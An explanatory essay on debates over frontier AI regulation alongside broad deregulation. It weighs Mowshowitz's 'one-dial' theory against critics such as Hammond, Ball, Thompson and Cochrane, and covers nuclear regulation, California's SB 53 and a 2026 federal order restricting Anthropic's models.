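Samuel Hammond proposed deregulation and AI oversight together in a set of theses written for the Foundation for American Innovation before the 2024 election. He argued that you can be an accelerationist about housing, transport and healthcare, wanting them developed as fast as possible, and still worry about AI. He wanted safety tests and disclosures from the leading AI companies, which would be identified for now by a compute threshold. He also wanted broad deregulation across most other sectors.

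Hammond adds to Mowshowitz's case for deregulation by arguing that legislators wrote existing laws expecting imperfect enforcement. If AI makes monitoring cheap, those laws will become stricter in practice without anyone voting for it, so Hammond wants to loosen them. This argument also weakens Mowshowitz's old defence of SB 1047, because lenient enforcement may not last.

On AI itself, Hammond calls for less regulation in his theses than Mowshowitz does. He supports testing and disclosure but does not propose a general power to halt training. He also advises states to avoid a patchwork of AI safety rules, whereas Mowshowitz defends the state laws. But Hammond shares Mowshowitz's view that creating superintelligence is inherently dangerous. He thinks people could use advanced AI to cure diseases and speed up science without ever building superintelligence.

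Ball has since explained his own exception in *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026). He opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", rejects pauses and bans, and is sceptical that AI will kill everyone. Yet he supports rules against catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, banks or power plants. He argues that such disasters are very bad and that defending the country is one of the state's main purposes.

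His economic reason is similar to Soares's. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, Anthropic, which Ball valued at $800 billion, could not pay for it, so the company has too little reason to spend money preventing such damage.

Ball's last reason is that the national security agencies will take an interest in dangerous models whatever libertarians say. He fears the agencies would try to keep frontier AI for themselves, so he wants to define a limited role for the state in advance, with private institutions between the state and the AI companies. Mowshowitz's 2023 plan, by contrast, would give the state itself the power to stop training.

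Former allies denounced Ball as a turncoat over even this narrow exception, according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'* (2026). Critics who consider any exception a betrayal must also explain who would pay the $5 trillion.

### Fear of change

In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), James Pethokoukis, who writes about economic growth at the American Enterprise Institute, attributes calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence to an aversion to the risk and disruption that capitalism brings. He finds that aversion across the political spectrum and considers the calls inevitable. In *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026), he adds that AI doomers borrowed their script from Frank Herbert's science fiction.

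The best support for this view is historical. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, is reassured by how past technologies improved people's lives. *The Enemies of Progress*, an essay in the newsletter From the New World, groups fear of AI with panics about factory machines, nuclear energy and genetically modified crops. It says that activists used apocalyptic talk and outdated reactor designs to win a 1974 law that promised sensible guardrails, and that the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission then in effect banned new plants for 50 years. "Banned" is too strong, since two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, but the example is awkward for anyone who wants both more nuclear power and a new regulator for AI.

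Fear of change doesn't fit Mowshowitz well, though. He wants to scrap century-old shipping rules, build much more housing and let AI give medical advice. Fear of change would better explain the views of someone who opposes both apartment blocks and data centres.

It also does not show that the danger is small, because frightened people are sometimes right. The historical record is better evidence and a good reason to begin with a low estimate of the risk. But it can't include a technology that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to record it. *The techno-optimist's fallacy*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, accepts that activists regulated nuclear power until it was uneconomic, but maintains that nuclear fission can be pretty dangerous. Hammond similarly argues that an idea can sound like the plot of a science fiction film and still be physically possible.

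Some people want to slow AI down for the sake of progress. Rao (2026) writes in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pethokoukis's newsletter has explored the opposite idea, that faster may be safer, in *AI acceleration*. If the danger came from spending years with half-controlled systems, moving faster would leave less time for accidents, but it would not help with the danger Mowshowitz fears, which is that superintelligence will be built before anyone knows how to control it.

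### Liberty before survival

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, raises an objection that better forecasts might not settle. In a September 2026 essay on pacing, he called the idea of a national or global regulator of intelligence so off-putting that he would "rather roll the dice". He concluded, "Surviving isn't everything; living freely counts for an awful lot as well" (quoted in Reece, 2026). A week later, in *Frontier Overhangs*, he appealed to New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die" (Thompson, 2026).

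Thompson also doubts that anyone can foresee the future, and he trusts people to work things out as they go. He complains that some AI safety advocates give everyone who might ever exist the same moral weight as people alive today, which makes almost any precaution look worthwhile. Mowshowitz's case does not depend on that view, because extinction would kill everyone alive now.

Thompson's objection is strongest if the loss of liberty would be permanent. The philosopher Toby Ord has described a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian government uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. *AI acceleration* compares this outcome to extinction. Mowshowitz wants international controls because a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to correct. If the controls themselves could lead to a tyranny that nobody could overthrow, the same worry would count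 against them.

But leaving the companies alone may not protect liberty either. Compact points out that many people in the industry believe they are building a tool for technocratic world government, which classical liberals warn against. Ball replied that he does not expect AI to produce a single world authority. If he is wrong, someone who puts liberty first might have reason to restrict developers too.

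A person may also choose to die for freedom, but a developer who risks human extinction risks the lives of people who would choose differently. Thompson could answer that a global regulator would also impose its rules on people who object. The harm principle does not determine which imposition is worse.

For those who accept the harm principle, the case for Mowshowitz's controls depends largely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. If the chance were one in a billion, few people would want the controls, and Ball's narrow rule on misuse might be enough. If it were one in ten, Ball's economic argument about a $5 trillion cyberattack would apply far more strongly to extinction. Thompson does not say what odds he would accept. Someone who thought life under a global regulator was worse than death would refuse the controls at any odds.

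## Can a narrow exception stay narrow?

Even if frontier AI deserves an exception in principle, the governments that produced the Jones Act and NEPA would have to write and enforce it. Critics expect the usual lobbies and officials to widen it until it covers useful AI and perhaps other technologies. They draw on public choice, the study of how the interests of voters, officials and lobbies shape what governments do. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, asks whether a proposed fix targets the point where the risk arises or hands policymakers a big hammer with "AI" written on it.

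Mowshowitz set out a version of this charge himself in June 2023, in an essay called "The Dial of Progress".

### The one-dial theory

The essay began with Mowshowitz trying to explain why two men he admired, the economist Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, had made arguments about AI that he found bizarrely poor. Cowen had just responded to a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Andreessen had published his views on AI's dangers and benefits. Mowshowitz wanted an explanation that did not require them to be foolish or ill-intentioned.

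Mowshowitz guessed that they believe society has a single dial for progress. Turning it up brings homes, power plants and discoveries, along with some accidents and lost jobs, while turning it down means people need permission for more and more of what they do. Ideally, society would turn up everything except the few technologies that could kill everyone, but on this theory the political system can't make so fine a distinction. The public takes a warning about superintelligence as a complaint about technology in general. The resulting rules protect established companies, obstruct "mundane utility" (his term for the everyday usefulness of existing AI) and make it harder to build everything else, without preventing a catastrophe.

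Someone who believed this would have a reason to promote progress in public, even when individual arguments for it are weak, and to raise the risk of extinction only in private with people who could do something about it.

Mowshowitz's main parallel is Covid. He says a sensible government would have weighed the costs and benefits of each precaution, but instead one camp always wanted more restrictions, the other wanted normal life back, and they fought over how strict the restrictions should be overall. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson suggested allowing small groups to infect themselves deliberately and then isolate, to reduce the total harm. Cowen answered that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread unchecked, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". That remark, which was about the pandemic rather than AI, is the closest Cowen comes in the essay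 to stating the theory himself.

Even with Covid there was more than one dial. Advice on masks, surfaces, outdoor gatherings and singing gradually improved, which Mowshowitz credits to people who kept supporting sensible precautions while opposing silly ones. He concludes that the single dial "somewhat exists".

### What Cowen has written

The theory is Mowshowitz's reconstruction. He acknowledged on EconTalk (2023), a podcast hosted by the economist Russ Roberts, that Cowen "thinks that this is not what he is doing".

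Cowen's published reasons are different. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he says most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble in which their country was dominant and technology changed slowly. He argues that this period is ending whatever anyone decides about AI, and that nobody can foresee the results. The episode description he reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) adds that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state over an uncertain danger. This last point overlaps with the one-dial theory, since both rest on distrust of what governments would do with the power. But someone could hold all these views and still think voters can distinguish regulating language models from regulating housing.

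In July 2026 Cowen also signed "We Must Act Now", a statement by economists that asked for "guardrails" and institutions to steer AI. A strict believer in one dial would have refused. His signature is weak evidence that he isn't one, though, because the only risk the statement names is job losses and, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the organisers won broad agreement by keeping the text vague.

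Roberts suggested that the dial measures control rather than progress, and that some people are uneasy whenever others act without permission. Mowshowitz replied that hardly anyone thinks of themselves as favouring control, and that people would say they favour safety or responsibility. His simpler explanation for the economists was that they have seen regulation fail so often that they start with a strong presumption against it, and then look for a plausible story in which AI turns out fine. This seems more likely than that they make bad arguments on purpose as a strategy, and it doesn't require anyone to believe in a dial.

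A commenter on the essay objected that countries had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping technology as a whole. Those examples refute the strict version of the theory but not the weaker one that Mowshowitz accepts.

### His answer and his offer

Mowshowitz wrote that if the dial were real and he controlled it, he would, on any practical margin, "crank that sucker as high as it can go", AI included. He admitted that this might get everyone killed, perhaps sooner, but he expected prosperity to make people careful enough with AI to justify the gamble.

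His exception depends on governments being able to treat AI separately. If he became convinced they couldn't, his 2023 reasoning would lead him to support deregulating everything, including AI. That gamble looks worse now that he thinks AI able to overthrow governments might be a year away, because prosperity would have little time to help.

Mowshowitz ended the essay by offering the other side several trades. The two sides could discuss openly how far the theory is true and which measures would work. People worried about extinction could focus on AI companies and key officials instead of the general public, in return for private support. They could ask for more spending on safety rather than a slowdown. Mowshowitz cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion to put as much money and effort into preventing disaster as into making AI more capable. Both sides could work harder on housing,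 energy, transport and science. Anyone tired of debating extinction could politely decline instead of making unsound arguments.

Mowshowitz has kept his side of the last trade through Balsa. The trade over publicity was less realistic because, as another commenter observed, a mass movement against AI might form whether or not the experts wanted one. By December 2023, Mowshowitz was himself publicly calling for a power to restrict training.

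### Do rules accumulate?

On EconTalk, Mowshowitz described how one restriction helps justify the next. If hairdressers need a licence and pilots need 1,500 hours in the air, needing the state's permission to work starts to look normal, and anyone who wants to work without it has to explain why. A licence for frontier AI would add another precedent.

Nuclear power is the usual warning about regulation. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, wrote in July 2026 that the people who "steered" it had destroyed it. But in the first few years after it opened in January 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued construction permits for more than a dozen reactors that later operated. People who say the commission in effect banned new plants overlook those permits. The number of working American reactors roughly doubled between 1975 and 1990, to about 110, and nuclear power still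 supplies nearly a fifth of the country's electricity.

The commission issued no permit to build a power reactor between 1978 and 2012. For most of that time no utility applied for one. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected, interest rates had risen, and utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. But safety rules also made the plants under construction slower and more expensive to finish, which gave utilities another reason not to order more.

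Nuclear regulation became stricter without the strictness spreading to coal plants or housing, which counts against the one-dial theory. A defender of the theory could reply that NEPA, California's environmental review law and the new nuclear regulator all arrived within five years, so a single change of mood may have produced all three.

Rules on frontier AI would harm Mowshowitz's aims more by spreading to other uses than by getting stricter. Supporters of nuclear power wanted reactors built, so delay defeated their purpose. Mowshowitz is prepared to see frontier training delayed or stopped, but he wants to protect medical advice and other everyday uses of AI, which the rules would restrict if they spread.

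### Incumbents and officials

Rules tend to favour large companies, which can spread the cost of complying over more customers. In 2025 Peter Goettler of the Cato Institute argued that AI rules with thresholds based on model size or computing power would inherently favour them too. Mowshowitz agrees that regulation typically has this effect, but he calls the claim a "zombie lie" when it is made about thresholds, because a rule that applies only to the largest developers exempts newcomers.

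Mowshowitz is right as long as the newcomers stay small. A start-up that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually cross the threshold, though by then its computing bill would probably far exceed the cost of filing reports. Licensing is a bigger problem. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that it could end up protecting existing companies from competition. Cochrane explained why they might want that protection in *AI Must We Act Now*, a Cato Institute podcast interview. A company that has spent $100 billion on a model that will soon be out of date does not want a rival building on its ideas. If officials decide which models may go on sale, well-connected companies have an advantage that no threshold removes.

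Cochrane mainly objects that officials don't know enough. He ridiculed the economists' statement for asking policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He wants anyone proposing a rule to identify a market failure, show how the rule would fix it and consider how the regulator might fail. He thinks people should deal with AI's problems as they appear, as they did with aircraft, which Orville Wright flew without instructions from a regulator.

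This is a strong reply to a statement about jobs, because governments can respond to unemployment once they see it. It is a weaker reply to one about extinction, because nobody could respond afterwards. But Mowshowitz still has to address the ways a regulator could fail. Cochrane predicts that an official checking whether a chatbot is safe would start by asking it who really won the 2020 election, and that the approval process would turn into censorship.

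Mowshowitz has supplied further evidence for Cochrane's side. In his 2025 column answering Goettler, he wrote that the government, citing unspecified security concerns, had stopped work on a nearly finished offshore wind farm. The Interior Secretary later said that drones might attack through it. The Energy Secretary had claimed that covering the entire planet in solar panels would produce only 20 percent of the world's energy, which was too low by a factor of at least a thousand.

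Officials like these would decide when a training run was too dangerous. Mowshowitz could answer that stopping a training run takes less expertise than steering an industry, and that a safety case makes the developer produce the evidence. But officials must still judge that evidence. They can also cite national security to hide a bad decision about a model as easily as a bad decision about a wind farm.

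### Is AI the only route left?

One reader told Mowshowitz that housing and energy reform is hopeless. The reader wrote that the argument for a new rule always sounds better than the argument for removing one, and that high-status institutions argue for new rules while people with less standing argue for removing them. In the reader's view, AI can escape this problem because researchers in other countries can reproduce it under different laws. The reader had dropped out of medical school and expected everyone now alive to die of old age unless AI transformed medicine.

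Mowshowitz called this defeatism. He replied that campaigners for more housing were having some success and that research on ageing would improve. He added that if the reader did not care whether humanity outlived him, that would explain their disagreement, since Mowshowitz would also take the gamble if he felt that way.

The reader was right that laws are hard to repeal, as the Jones Act's survival for a century shows. But a single large success is enough to refute his claim that reform is impossible.

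### California turns two dials

On June 30, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, AB 130 and SB 131, that loosened the California Environmental Quality Act, the state's counterpart to NEPA. AB 130 exempts most urban housing on sites of up to 20 acres from environmental review if it fits local plans and meets certain other conditions. SB 131 exempts several other kinds of project, including day-care centres and some factories. Newsom had made the state budget depend on the changes.

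On September 29 he signed SB 53, the frontier AI law. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on new models when they release them. Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

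In one summer, California's governor and legislature made housing easier to build and required frontier AI developers to disclose more. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53, the AI law, and helped write the housing reforms. This is hard to reconcile with a strict theory that regulation tightens or loosens in every field at once.

It is much weaker evidence that AI powers stay narrow. California also wanted to regulate other uses of AI, and two weeks after signing SB 53 Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots. In 2026 he ordered a review of how the state might respond if AI disrupted the labour market. The options included worker-owned companies and subsidised employment, which amused Cochrane, who called them old answers in search of a new question. These measures may have had nothing to do with SB 53, since teenagers' use of chatbots and fear of unemployment would have worried politicians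 anyway.

SB 53 also gives California no power to stop a training run. New York and Illinois have passed comparable laws that don't grant that power either. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, which gives officials little power to abuse, and it has been in force only since January 2026.

### The June 2026 order

The federal government has used a much stronger power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On June 2 President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework for companies to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. The order said it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

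Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, Lawfare reported. Customers got them back on July 1.

The department sent its instructions in a secret letter, which Bloomberg published four days later. The department relied on export controls, which traditionally cover goods or technology that move from one country to another. Here, though, the models stayed on the company's servers and foreigners sent them questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats as unsettled whether answering such a question counts as an export. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the move as unprecedented.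 The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the bureau responsible had already stretched its powers to cover surveillance companies.

On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders still don't know which models it covers. Conner had made the case at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), so the two articles are one person's judgement. But critics with quite different politics agree. *The Fable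 Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, describes the June directive as the preclearance that the president's order had ruled out.

This is the best evidence so far for the practical charge. A disclaimer of licensing lasted ten days, and officials stretched an export law to control who could use a product. Businesses that used Fable for ordinary work lost it along with everyone else, which is the damage to mundane utility that the one-dial theory predicts. The government targeted only a few of the most advanced models, but its discretion over them was broad because it published no standard that a company could meet. Conner warns that under such a system an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other.

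The episode is weaker evidence of what would happen under a law written for frontier AI, because officials acted without one. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes an administration that opposed AI regulation and then improvised it company by company. Mowshowitz can argue that officials used whatever powers they had because Congress hadn't created a limited one in advance. His opponents can reply that officials who read "export" so broadly would read "frontier" just as broadly.

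Security may not have been the only motive, either. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since February, when the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If officials were partly punishing a company they disliked, the order is weaker evidence of how regulators respond to dangerous models, though it makes Cochrane's fears about discretion look more reasonable.

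Conner still wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Those limits would have forced the Commerce Department to explain its June order and let Anthropic challenge it under clear rules. Even so, judges faced with a national security claim might not overrule the officials in time to matter.
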